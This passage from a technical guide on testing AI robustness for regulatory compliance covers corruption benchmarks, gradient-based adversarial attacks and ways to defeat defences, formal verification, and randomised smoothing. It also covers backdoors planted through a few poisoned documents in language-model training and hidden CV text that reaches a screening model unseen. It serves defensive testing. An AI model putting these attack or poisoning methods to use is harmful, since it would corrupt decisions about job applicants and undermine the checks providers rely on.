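*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 vision-language models under 133 conditions, made from 49 types of image change. One model, Molmo2-8B, answered 88.4% of questions correctly on clean images from MMBench, a general test of visual understanding. Its accuracy fell by only about 2 points on average across the 133 conditions, and by no more than 1 point under 38 of the 42 mild changes, but it fell by 33.9 points in the worst condition.

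The largest losses came from stretching images and from resampling them (recalculating them at a different size). Software often resizes images before passing them to a model, so in the screening system a severe loss could come from the company's own converter rather than from an applicant's scanner.

How bad an image looked to a person was a poor predictor of how much models' scores fell. On average across nine models, a slight frosted-glass blur lowered scores by 8.1 points, while a severe reduction in brightness lowered them by only 1.6. A tester who chooses conditions by eye, or tests only the most severe levels of a few obvious ones, may therefore miss the conditions that lower scores most.

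Cheng and colleagues report worst-case results on 812 questions about images with text, using five types of damage at three levels. They divide each model's lowest accuracy by its accuracy on clean images. Averaged over 18 systems, this worst-case retention was 0.83 for documents, receipts and similar material but 0.68 for charts, tables and geometry. CVs often contain tables, so a provider shouldn't assume that a model that reads plain paragraphs well can also read tables.

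They selected the five types of damage partly because these showed differences between models, and don't claim to imitate real conditions. They left out coarse pixels, which did the most harm in their pilot, because the text became unreadable. Leaving them out is sensible for comparing models, but a provider who drops a condition for this reason would need to show that such files don't occur, or that the system sends them to a person.

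### Choosing a model on clean data

A model that scores higher than another on clean data can score lower on damaged data. On the charts, tables and geometry in Cheng and colleagues' test, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scored 78.2% with clean images and Gemini-3-Flash scored 71.5%. In the worst condition for each, Qwen fell to about 49% and Gemini to about 62%.

The order can reverse again on another task. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) tests how well models recognise typography. Gemini-3-Flash was the most accurate of three models on clean images, at 66.7%, but fell 17.3 points to 49.4% under blur. A smaller Qwen3-VL model stayed between 46% and 53% in every condition. The researchers conclude that the best model on clean images was also the most fragile. Gemini did have the largest drop, but its accuracy under blur was still within Qwen's range. A buyer who chose Qwen for its smaller drop would therefore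 gain little or no accuracy on blurred images.

Speech systems show a similar reversal. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared models that process audio directly with pipelines in which Whisper, a speech recogniser, transcribes the audio for a language model. The test sentences were spoken by synthetic voices, with recordings of several people talking added as noise. When the noise was as loud as the speech, Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative fell from 90.4% to 80.2%. The stronger pipeline lost 2.6 points, so Gemini went from 2.0 points ahead to 5.6 points behind.

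A separate reading stage doesn't always help. In Cheng and colleagues' test on documents and similar images, GPT-5.1 scored 60.6% when it read the images directly and 52.9% when another program extracted the text first. The extra program also lowered its worst-case retention from 0.88 to 0.75. Whisper's training on 680,000 hours of varied audio probably explains why it performed so well on noisy recordings. The screening company's converter may not have had comparable training on bad scans, so the company should test different converters with the same language model before choosing one.

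All these models have newer successors, so the rankings are already out of date. The provider needs to repeat such comparisons on its own task with the versions it will use.

### Testing again when conditions change

A system can become less robust even if its developers don't retrain it. Moving a network to different hardware may change the precision of its calculations, for instance when a supplier compresses a model to run it more cheaply. The ISO/IEC draft recommends statistical tests after such a change to check that the system still meets its thresholds. The screening company can reuse its paired method by running the old and new versions on the same clean files and the same scans, then counting every result that differs, even if recall is unchanged.

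Once the system is in use, the draft requires the provider to collect new representative data regularly and to test more often where the risk is higher. For example, if more applicants start sending phone photographs, a test set of flatbed scans no longer represents the inputs, even though the system has not changed.

For systems that keep learning, the draft requires tests on both new and old data. A screening system that has adapted to phone photographs may have got worse at reading flatbed scans, and a test on recent applications alone wouldn't show this.

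## Measuring robustness to adversarial inputs

A worn scanner damages CVs at random, so the company can test a random sample to estimate how often bad scans cause errors. An attacker deliberately looks for a change that causes an error. A test of adversarial robustness therefore has to search for the worst input within stated limits, and its result depends on how well the tester searches.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. A typical case is a photograph of a horse with added noise that is too faint for a person to notice but makes a model mistake the horse for a ship. The draft cybersecurity standard prEN 18282, which iTeh Standards lists for publication in January 2027, defines the term similarly, using the phrase "small perturbation". It defines prompt injection separately, so a provider whose system uses a language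 model needs other tests as well.

### Setting the limits of a test

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines a test's threat model as the limits it sets on the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. No system could pass a test without such limits. For example, an applicant allowed to change anything in a CV could replace it with a better candidate's CV.

An attacker can aim for any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). An applicant to the screening company's customers wants to turn "unsuitable" into "suitable", so the company should run its attacks on unsuitable applications. Including suitable applications would make the result less clear, because applicants have no reason to seek rejection.

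An attacker's knowledge of a model ranges from white-box, where the attacker has the whole model and knows its defences, through grey-box and black-box to no-box, where the attacker has no knowledge of the model and no direct access to it. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains that researchers mostly test white-box because it allows the strongest attacks, and so measures a defence most accurately, and because a defence that relies on secrecy fails once the secret is out. Applicants usually have almost no access, but they can develop an attack on a similar model and hope that it transfers. According to *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026), earlier work found that attacks can transfer much less well when the two models differ in architecture, data source or balance of classes.

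For images, testers usually limit the change with a norm, a mathematical measure of size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 means that no colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by more than 8. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. Testers can also limit how many pixels may change.

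Accuracy under attack depends heavily on the perturbation limit. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that one type of network, trained to resist attacks on small images, had an accuracy under attack of 47.0% at a limit of 8/255, 22.3% at 16/255 and 11.5% at 32/255. If a report gives only one of these figures without its limit, readers cannot tell how robust the network is.

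The computing budget is the number of times the attack may run the model. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, which gives every attack the same budget and ranks attacks by how close the changes they find are in size to the smallest successful changes found by any tested attack. A provider can use such a ranking to show that it didn't choose a weak attack.

### Robust accuracy and gradient attacks

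Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly whatever allowed change the attacker makes:

robust accuracy = (1/n) × Σ min over δ of 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ], where the size of δ is at most ε

Here f is the model, xᵢ an input, yᵢ its correct label, δ the change and ε the limit. The term 1[…] is 1 if the classification is correct and 0 if not, so a single successful change sets it to 0. Testers cannot try every δ, so they run an attack and count the inputs that the model classifies correctly both before and after it.

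Suppose a model classifies 890 of 1,000 inputs correctly, and an attack then makes it misclassify 240 of those 890. Measured robust accuracy is 650/1,000, or 65.0%. The attack success rate is 240/890, or 27.0%, if the tester counts only inputs the model originally classified correctly. Both figures come from the same test, so the report has to state which inputs it counts.

The simplest standard attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It uses the loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse, and the gradient, which shows how the loss responds to each input value. FGSM moves every value by the full limit in whichever direction raises the loss:

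x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss at x)

Faint changes to an image can have a large effect on a model's output because their effects add up. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Suppose that each contributes to a score with a weight of 0.01, positive or negative. Moving every value by 8/255 in the worst direction changes the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. Moving each by the same amount in a random direction typically changes the score by only about 0.02, because most of the effects cancel out. Good results with random noise are therefore poor evidence that a model can resist an attacker.

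Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead of one large one. It starts from a random point within the limit, takes a step that raises the loss, resets any value that exceeds the limit to the limit, and repeats. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used 40 steps to test their models and 10 in adversarial training. In adversarial training, the most common defence, developers attack the training images and teach the model to classify them correctly.

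ISO/IEC's draft of 24029-3 covers adversarial robustness in one paragraph. A tester can measure it as the misclassification rate at "a fixed maximum input perturbation", using methods such as FGSM and PGD. The paragraph doesn't specify a norm, a perturbation size, or the attacker's knowledge or budget, or require attacks designed around the system's own defences. A provider could run a single step of FGSM with a tiny perturbation limit and truthfully report that it had used a method named in the draft. The draft's general rules, which require providers to justify their perturbations and thresholds, are a better basis for judging such a test. The contents list of prEN 18282 is more promising, with headings for choosing relevant attacks, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and acceptance criteria.

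### Why a failed attack proves little

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. If a better attack breaks another 50 of the 1,000 inputs, the figure falls from 65.0% to 60.0%, and no further attack can raise it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that an attacker needs only one way through a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Only a mathematical proof can give a guaranteed lower bound.

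Many defences have looked strong because they blocked the tester's method without removing the weakness. PGD needs a useful gradient. If a defence rounds the input, adds random noise or uses a very long chain of calculations, the gradient may be missing, erratic or unusable, even though the harmful inputs still exist. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on this effect. When calculating gradients, they replaced the rounding step with a smooth approximation and averaged over many draws of the random noise. Their attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially, reducing accuracy to 0% for four of them. Adversarial training did not rely on this effect, and the version they examined kept 47% accuracy.

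They also describe five signs that a test has failed to find the real weaknesses:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones.
- Attacks fail on some inputs even with no limit on the change.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger limit doesn't raise the success rate.

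An assessor can check a report for these signs in a few minutes, and any of them is a good reason to send it back. Passing this check isn't enough for a report to be accepted. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although some defences obscure gradients without showing the signs.

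Researchers test defences against adversarial inputs with adaptive attacks, which are designed to target a particular defence. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with such a test, but the tests were often poor. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke all 13 defences they chose from leading conferences. Many of the defences' developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive testing can't be fully automated, because no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences.

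Accuracy under attack still drops sharply when the attacker knows about the defence. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested simple defences for AI agents that read images of web pages. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who didn't know about the defence and 8.3% against one who did. With random noise, the figures were 39.6% and 12.1%. The screening company's converter also compresses images, so a tester whose attacks don't account for the converter could easily mistake it for protection.

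AI can now do some of the work of building adaptive attacks. In *AutoAdvExBench*, a 2025 benchmark, the strongest combination of AI agents broke 87% of defences written as textbook exercises and 37% of real ones taken from research. Those agents used models such as Claude Opus 4, which are now several generations old, so today's agents would probably do better. Cost is therefore a weak reason for a provider to leave out adaptive attacks.

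### AutoAttack and RobustBench

The usual remedy for badly chosen attacks is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth, Square Attack, works without gradients. The tester has no settings to adjust. An input counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds, so the set can break more inputs than any single attack.

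*Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review by an independent researcher, summarises the results AutoAttack's creators got when they ran it on more than 50 published defences. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the leaderboard's 186 hardened models with ordinary ones. The table gives the most robust model in each category. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small images in 10 and 100 classes, respectively, and ImageNet contains larger photographs.

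| Images and limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model, clean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

These were the leading results in July 2026, although the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024. After more than a decade of research, the best defended model still gets a quarter of the simplest images wrong when an attacker may change each colour value by about 3% of its range.

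A score of 100% isn't a sensible target, though. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model, and some no longer looked like their original label. They estimate that people would score only about 90% on such a test, and that the scores of ever larger models trained on more data would also level off near 90%. Their study of human judgement was small, but it shows that an attacker limited to 8/255 can sometimes change what the picture shows.

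Good results under one norm may not carry over to another. Talluri describes a benchmark that ran nine attacks at 20 strengths on 16 models. Judged by the worst attack, the models did worse than random guessing. A fixed set of attacks also misses some vulnerable inputs. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compared a new attack that changes only a few pixels with the standard set of attacks of that kind. On CIFAR-10, the new attack succeeded on 455 inputs that the standard set missed, and the standard set succeeded on 263 that the new attack missed. A provider should use AutoAttack as a minimum and add at least one attack designed for its own system.

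### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Hardened models are less accurate on clean data. The most robust model in each category scores between 4 and 21 points below the best ordinary model. Part of that gap comes from older or smaller designs, so Bunzel also compared hardened models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and found an average gap of between 3.5 and 17.5 points. About half of these comparisons used only a similar design, but the exact matches gave much the same range, from 4.0 to 14.0 points. Nolte and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether the conflict between robustness and accuracy is unavoidable, but a provider choosing among existing models has to deal with it either way.

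Hardening the model could make the screening company reject too many suitable applicants. Suppose it lowers recall from 85% to 80% and cuts the success rate of attacks from 30% to 10%. In a vacancy with 500 suitable and 9,500 unsuitable applicants, 25 more suitable people are rejected. If 1% of the unsuitable applicants attack the system, 19 fewer of those 95 attacks succeed. The company would do better to look for a defence that doesn't affect honest applicants, such as a converter that discards invisible text. Whatever it chooses, the file should show that it made this comparison.

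### When small pixel changes are the wrong threat

The pixel tests model an attacker who can change every pixel value, but only slightly. This fits someone who uploads a digital image, but it poorly reflects how many high-risk systems could be attacked.

In tabular data, such as a credit application, the columns have different units and the applicant can't control some of them. A limit of 3% on every field would let an attacker change their age but not open a second bank account. The tester would do better to list which fields an applicant can change, by how much and at what cost, and to reject impossible combinations, such as ten years' employment at the age of 20. The tester should also distinguish evasion from lying. If an applicant invents a degree and the system accepts it, the remedy is to check certificates.

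An attacker who alters a physical object in front of a camera can't control individual pixels but can make a large change to a small area, for instance with a sticker. The change has to work from different distances and angles and in different light. A digital test that limits the change to each pixel to 8/255 excludes the sticker and includes faint noise that the camera probably wouldn't capture. The tester should print the object and photograph it across the system's domain of use.

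*Q-MALDetect* (2026) tested a detector that turns programs into images and classifies them as harmless or malicious. Changing pixels arbitrarily may produce a file that no longer runs, so the study also tested edits that real programs could contain. A preprocessing step that removed some of the pixel noise made these edits more effective, raising one type's success rate from 32.9% to 39.7%. Adversarial training that included realistic edits reduced the same attack's success rate to 9.0%. A provider that tested only pixel noise might have added the preprocessing step and made its product more vulnerable to realistic edits.

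CVs are closer to those programs than to photographs. An applicant edits words, layout and hidden content, and a gradient step can't add 3% to a word. The company could adapt the standard test like this:

| Choice | Standard image test | Test for the screening system |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong class | Turn "unsuitable" into "suitable" |
| Knowledge | Full access to the model | Knows the vacancy and the defences, but can't see the score |
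| Allowed change | At most 4/255 or 8/255 per colour value | Any edit that leaves the facts true and the printed page presentable |
| Budget | Fixed by AutoAttack | 20 edited versions of each application |
| Result | Robust accuracy | Share of applications with at least one successful version |

The last row matters because the company's specification counts attempts, allowing at most 1% of those with hidden text to succeed. Suppose testers make 20 versions of each of 200 unsuitable applications, and 30 of the 4,000 attempts succeed. The system passes with a rate of 0.75%. But if those 30 successes come from 24 different applications, an applicant who tried all 20 versions would succeed in 12% of cases. The company should set one threshold for the success rate per attempt and another for the rate per application.

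The test should also include simple changes to the input, because an applicant is more likely to copy a trick from a video than to use a gradient-based attack. *Old Tricks, New Models* examines commercial image-moderation services using ordinary transformations that nobody had optimised against them, because these can also work as attacks.

### What a model test shows about a system

Testing the model by itself lets the tester use gradients, repeat the test easily after every update and trace a failure to its cause. The result also applies if an attacker obtains a copy of the model. Article 15(5) mentions inputs designed to make "the AI model" make a mistake, so an authority may well expect such a test.

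A weakness in the model may be impossible to exploit in the full system. Faint noise in a digital CV disappears if the converter passes only the extracted text to the language model. The reverse is more dangerous. Even if the model resists every edit to its text, the converter can still extract text from a hidden layer of the CV and pass it to the model without a recruiter seeing it. Tramèr and colleagues advise attacking the full defence, including any preprocessing, which is also sound advice for testing a whole product.

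The company should therefore use model tests to find weaknesses and set its pass mark on the complete system. The testers attacking the system should know how the converter and the detectors work, or the result may not hold against an attacker who does, as happened with JPEG compression. If the company rents its language model and can't see the gradients, it should ask the supplier for white-box results under the written agreement that the amended Act requires. Those results cover the supplier's model on the supplier's task, so they support the company's own test but can't replace it.

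### Poisoned data and poisoned models

All these attacks happen while the system is in use, but Article 15(5) also covers earlier attacks through training data or pre-trained components. The most worrying kind is a backdoor, which *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (2026) describes as a hidden trigger that an attacker inserts into part of the training data, so that the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. The risk is greatest when data or trained models come from untrusted sources. In the screening system, a trigger might be an unusual phrase that makes the model accept any CV containing it. The company's accuracy test would miss this backdoor because none of its 2,000 applications contains the phrase.

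An attacker may need very little data to poison a language model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) reports training models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor at every size, although the largest models had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and a subtler one might need more documents. Still, a provider can't argue that a data source is safe just because it supplies a tiny share of the training data.

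No test can show that a model is free of backdoors, but a company can gather three kinds of evidence. The first is a provenance record for each batch of training data, listing its origin, who collected and labelled it, any changes made and a checksum (a short code that changes if the file does). If a source is later found to be compromised, the company can locate the data from that source, remove them and retrain the model. The record doesn't show that the data were originally clean.

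The company can also check its pre-trained components. It should download models only from the supplier, compare checksums and refuse file formats that can run code when opened. prEN 18282 treats this kind of code execution as a separate attack. A matching checksum shows that nobody altered the model after the supplier published it. For anything earlier, the company depends on the supplier's records and should ask for them.

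The remaining evidence comes from trigger tests. The company can plant a harmless trigger phrase in a copy of its own training data, train a trial model on it and see whether its usual checks detect the phrase. Suppose the trial model marks 20 of 200 unsuitable applications as suitable without the phrase and 184 with it. The trigger works, and if the data checks missed it, they would probably miss a real one. This tests only the checks. To test the finished model, the company can add suspicious phrases from its data to unsuitable applications and count how many marks change. It can't try every possible phrase, because a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 400 million two-word triggers.

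The draft standard has a heading for poisoning-resistance tests, and its introduction acknowledges that some providers won't be able to use some techniques. They may then use alternative measures if they justify them in the technical documentation. A company that can't inspect its supplier's training data could rely on this, but it would need to record what it asked the supplier for and what it received.

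## Proving robustness with formal methods

Attack tests can find weaknesses but can't rule out others. For some networks, a provider can use mathematical techniques called formal methods to prove that no allowed change to an input alters the decision. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), Part 2 of the 24029 robustness series, describes how to select and apply these methods.

### What ISO/IEC 24029-2 asks for

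The standard describes a process in which the developer expresses the network as an exact mathematical model, states a requirement in mathematical terms, and runs a tool to check whether the model meets it. The tool returns a proof, a counterexample (an input that violates the requirement) or an inconclusive result.

For networks that make decisions, the standard recommends requiring stability, meaning that the output stays the same. The developer must define the region of inputs, the possible outputs and the stability expected. The criterion has to hold throughout the region, so passing on every example in a test set isn't enough. The question can be closed ("Is the decision stable for changes of up to 0.05?") or open ("What is the largest region in which it is stable?").

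Most proofs are local, meaning they cover only the region around one test input, such as every rotation of a car photograph by up to 5 degrees. A global proof covers all possible inputs. ISO/IEC considers global properties easier to define when each input has its own meaning. The inputs to an aircraft collision avoidance system, for example, describe the state of the aircraft, while a single pixel in a photograph has no meaning by itself.

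### A small network by hand

Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = 2h₁ − h₂

The ReLU operation, max(0, …), keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The system accepts if y is positive. For x₁ = 1.0 and x₂ = 0.5, both hidden units equal 0.5, so y is 0.5 and the system accepts. The developer wants to prove that it still accepts if each input changes by up to 0.05.

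Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a range. Here x₁ lies between 0.95 and 1.05 and x₂ between 0.45 and 0.55, so both hidden units lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The output is then at least 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2 and at most 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8. Since this whole range is positive, the calculation proves that the output is positive for every input within these bounds.

If each input may move by 0.10, the same method gives a range from −0.1 to 1.1, which is inconclusive. The −0.1 comes from combining the smallest h₁, which needs x₁ to be 0.9, with the largest h₂, which needs x₁ to be 1.1. Exact analysis rules out this impossible combination. Both hidden units stay positive throughout the region, so the ReLUs have no effect and the network simplifies to:

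y = 2(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = x₁ − 3x₂ + 1

The minimum, at x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.6, is 0.1, so the system always accepts. If the inputs may move by 0.15, the minimum is −0.1, at x₁ = 0.85 and x₂ = 0.65. That point is a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network on it.

| Largest change to each input | Interval range for y | Exact minimum of y | Result |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
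| 0.05 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.3 | Proof by intervals |
| 0.10 | −0.1 to 1.1 | 0.1 | Intervals inconclusive; proof by exact analysis |
| 0.15 | −0.4 to 1.4 | −0.1 | Counterexample |

For changes of up to r, the interval method gives a lower bound of 0.5 − 6r, while the true minimum is 0.5 − 4r. The method can therefore prove the property only for changes below about 0.083, although the property holds for all changes below 0.125. Splitting the region narrows this gap. With changes of up to 0.10, cutting the range of x₁ into four equal strips gives interval lower bounds of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. All four are positive, which proves the property for the whole region. This technique, called branch and bound, is central to the best current tools.

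### Four families of methods

**Solvers** turn the network and the opposite of the requirement into a set of constraints and look for a solution. A solution is a counterexample, and if there is none, the requirement holds. The search is difficult because each ReLU can be on or off, so 30 undecided ReLUs allow more than a billion combinations. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that verifying such properties is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. Tools for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete, meaning that whatever they prove is true, but they fail to prove some true properties.

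**Abstract interpretation** calculates a simple shape that contains every possible output. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) lists intervals, zonotopes and polyhedra as suitable shapes. A zonotope records which values depend on the same input. In the small network, the developer can write x₁ as 1 + 0.1e₁ and x₂ as 0.5 + 0.1e₂, where e₁ and e₂ lie between −1 and 1. The output is then 0.5 + 0.1e₁ − 0.3e₂, which has the correct minimum of 0.1. The result is exact only because both ReLUs stay on. When a ReLU could be on or off, the shape has to enclose both cases, which makes it larger than the exact set of outputs.

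**Reachability analysis** suits a network that acts repeatedly, such as one that keeps a car at a safe distance from the car in front. The tool calculates every position the car could reach after each step and checks that none is too close. The standard treats deterministic environments, where an action always has the same effect, separately from non-deterministic ones.

**Model checking** usually means exploring all of a system's states to see whether a rule about the order of events always holds, such as a rule that an alarm sounds before a pump stops. The standard defines it as "formal expression of a theory", which doesn't convey this.

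### Proofs over the life cycle

For design and development, ISO/IEC deals with identifying the features a network recognises and checking separability, or how well it keeps classes apart. For verification and validation, it deals with covering parts of the input domain and measuring the impact of perturbations. In the small network, the four strips are parts of the domain, and 0.125 is the measure of how large a perturbation the decision can withstand.

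The standard has a separate clause on deployment. At this stage, developers often convert a network to another format or a lower numerical precision, and they should then repeat the proof on the converted version. For operation and monitoring, it covers robustness on the domain of operation and changes in robustness. If a sensor ages and its error grows from 0.05 to 0.15, the original proof is still true but no longer covers the inputs the system receives.

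### How far the tools reach

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an annual competition that provides the best evidence on current tools. The main track had 3,373 tasks, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool, Claude Code, so providers may soon be able to obtain verification software for their own kinds of network more easily.

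The winner's results varied greatly by task:

| Task | Parameters | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Electricity grid control | 4,000 to 680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
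| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu properties, the checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 checks within a limit of about two minutes per check. For VGG-16, a network with 138 million parameters, α,β-CROWN completed 15 proofs in 9 to 26 seconds each and the other three in about 18 minutes each. Some of these proofs covered changes to a single pixel, while others covered changes to as many as all 150,528 input values, so a claim that the network was verified means little unless it states the range of input changes covered.

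The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers are about 1,800 times smaller than VGG-16, yet 77 of their 200 tasks remained unsettled after 100 seconds each. This is partly because the team behind α,β-CROWN designed the task set and left out tasks that were easy to prove. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, also use operations that are hard to verify. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) explains that exact solvers based on linear arithmetic can't encode two of these, softmax and LayerNorm, because they involve exponentials and divisions.

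Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, in about a second each. The α,β-CROWN team had also removed tasks for which an attack found a counterexample, so this benchmark would rarely expose a false proof, and ACT's result needs confirmation. ACT gave ten incorrect results elsewhere in the competition. Even α,β-CROWN gave one, in a set of tasks with deliberately hidden counterexamples. A provider should therefore run two independently written tools. In the long term, Ladner and colleagues want tools to output proofs that can be checked separately.

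Attacks provide a further check on certified results. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* reports the largest change that a tool has certified alongside the smallest change with which an attack succeeded. The true limit must lie between the two, so if the certified figure is larger, there is an error. For the small network, intervals certify 0.083 and an attack might succeed at 0.15, and the true limit of 0.125 lies between them.

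### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and for which a tool proves that no allowed change alters the answer. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks that developers trained specifically to make proofs easier, with up to 1,000 seconds of checking per image:

| Images and ℓ∞ limit | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsettled |
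|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The wider network has a lower robustness figure at 2/255 because the tool ran out of time on more of its images, so it may not be less robust. If all its unsettled images were robust, its figure would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the narrower one.

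At a perturbation size of 8/255, the most robust network on the RobustBench leaderboard scores 75.3% under AutoAttack, while the certified network has a certified accuracy of 35.5%. Their clean accuracies are 93.6% and 57.2%. These gaps show what a provider currently gives up for a proof. Because the networks differ, the gap between 75.3% and 35.5% doesn't measure how much AutoAttack misses.

### Randomised smoothing

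Randomised smoothing gives a statistical guarantee without analysing the network's internal calculations, so it also works for larger models. In the basic method, described in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), the system adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If one class has a probability above 0.5 under the noise, the answer is certain to stay the same within some distance of the original input.

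For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the distance, known as the certified radius, is:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here p is a lower confidence bound on the probability of the most common class. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. R is an ℓ2 distance. If σ is 0.25, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1, and p is 0.90, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 0.32. An attacker can stay within that distance on a CIFAR-10 image by changing every colour value by about 1.5/255, or a single value by about 82/255.

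A larger radius needs many more runs. If all 1,000 noisy copies receive the same answer, p is only 99.3% at 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 0.62. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius rises to 0.95.

The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, so a provider that relies on it must also sell the smoothed version, which needs more computation. An ordinary classifier often handles noise badly. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that three older smoothing methods certify only 10% to 13% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 (the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes) if the network was not trained on noisy images. Since CIFAR-10 has ten classes, this is close to guessing. With such training, the best of the three certifies 69.8% at a radius of 0.5 and 29.2% at 3.0. Another remedy is to remove the noise with a diffusion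 model, a type of image generator, before classification.

The paper's own method reaches 86.1% and 81.0% at the same two radii and is nearly ten times faster. It calculates the effect of noise on a linear approximation of the network around each input. A provider that used these higher figures would have to show that the approximation is good enough for its own network, which isn't necessary with a method that runs the network itself on noisy copies of each input.

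*LipNeXt* (2026) concludes that randomised smoothing is unsuitable for security-critical uses because each image takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs and a small share of the certificates, typically below 0.1%, may be false. The objection about false certificates seems too strict for most high-risk systems, since Article 15 requires an appropriate level of robustness and most other test results in a provider's file will be less certain than these certificates. The amount of computation is the more serious problem, since smoothing 10,000 decisions with 1,000 copies each takes 10 million runs. *LipNeXt* instead limits how fast a network's output can change, which gives guarantees without sampling, and reports scaling this approach to models with billions of parameters.

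A smoothing certificate usually understates a model's robustness. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) found that robustness under attack exceeded certified accuracy in every comparison, by up to 30 percentage points. Some of that gap is due to the test, because the attacks came from a different model and were bounded in a different norm from the certificates.

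### Language models and the screening system

Large language models remain out of range for the kind of proof the screening company would want, that a mark stays the same for every harmless rewording of a CV. Recent work proves narrower things:

- *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies findings about the internal workings of BERT-tiny and GPT-2, two small and old language models, in a neighbourhood of particular inputs.
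- *BEAVER* (2025) is a deterministic verifier for language models that bounds the probability of an answer meeting a given constraint, one prompt at a time.
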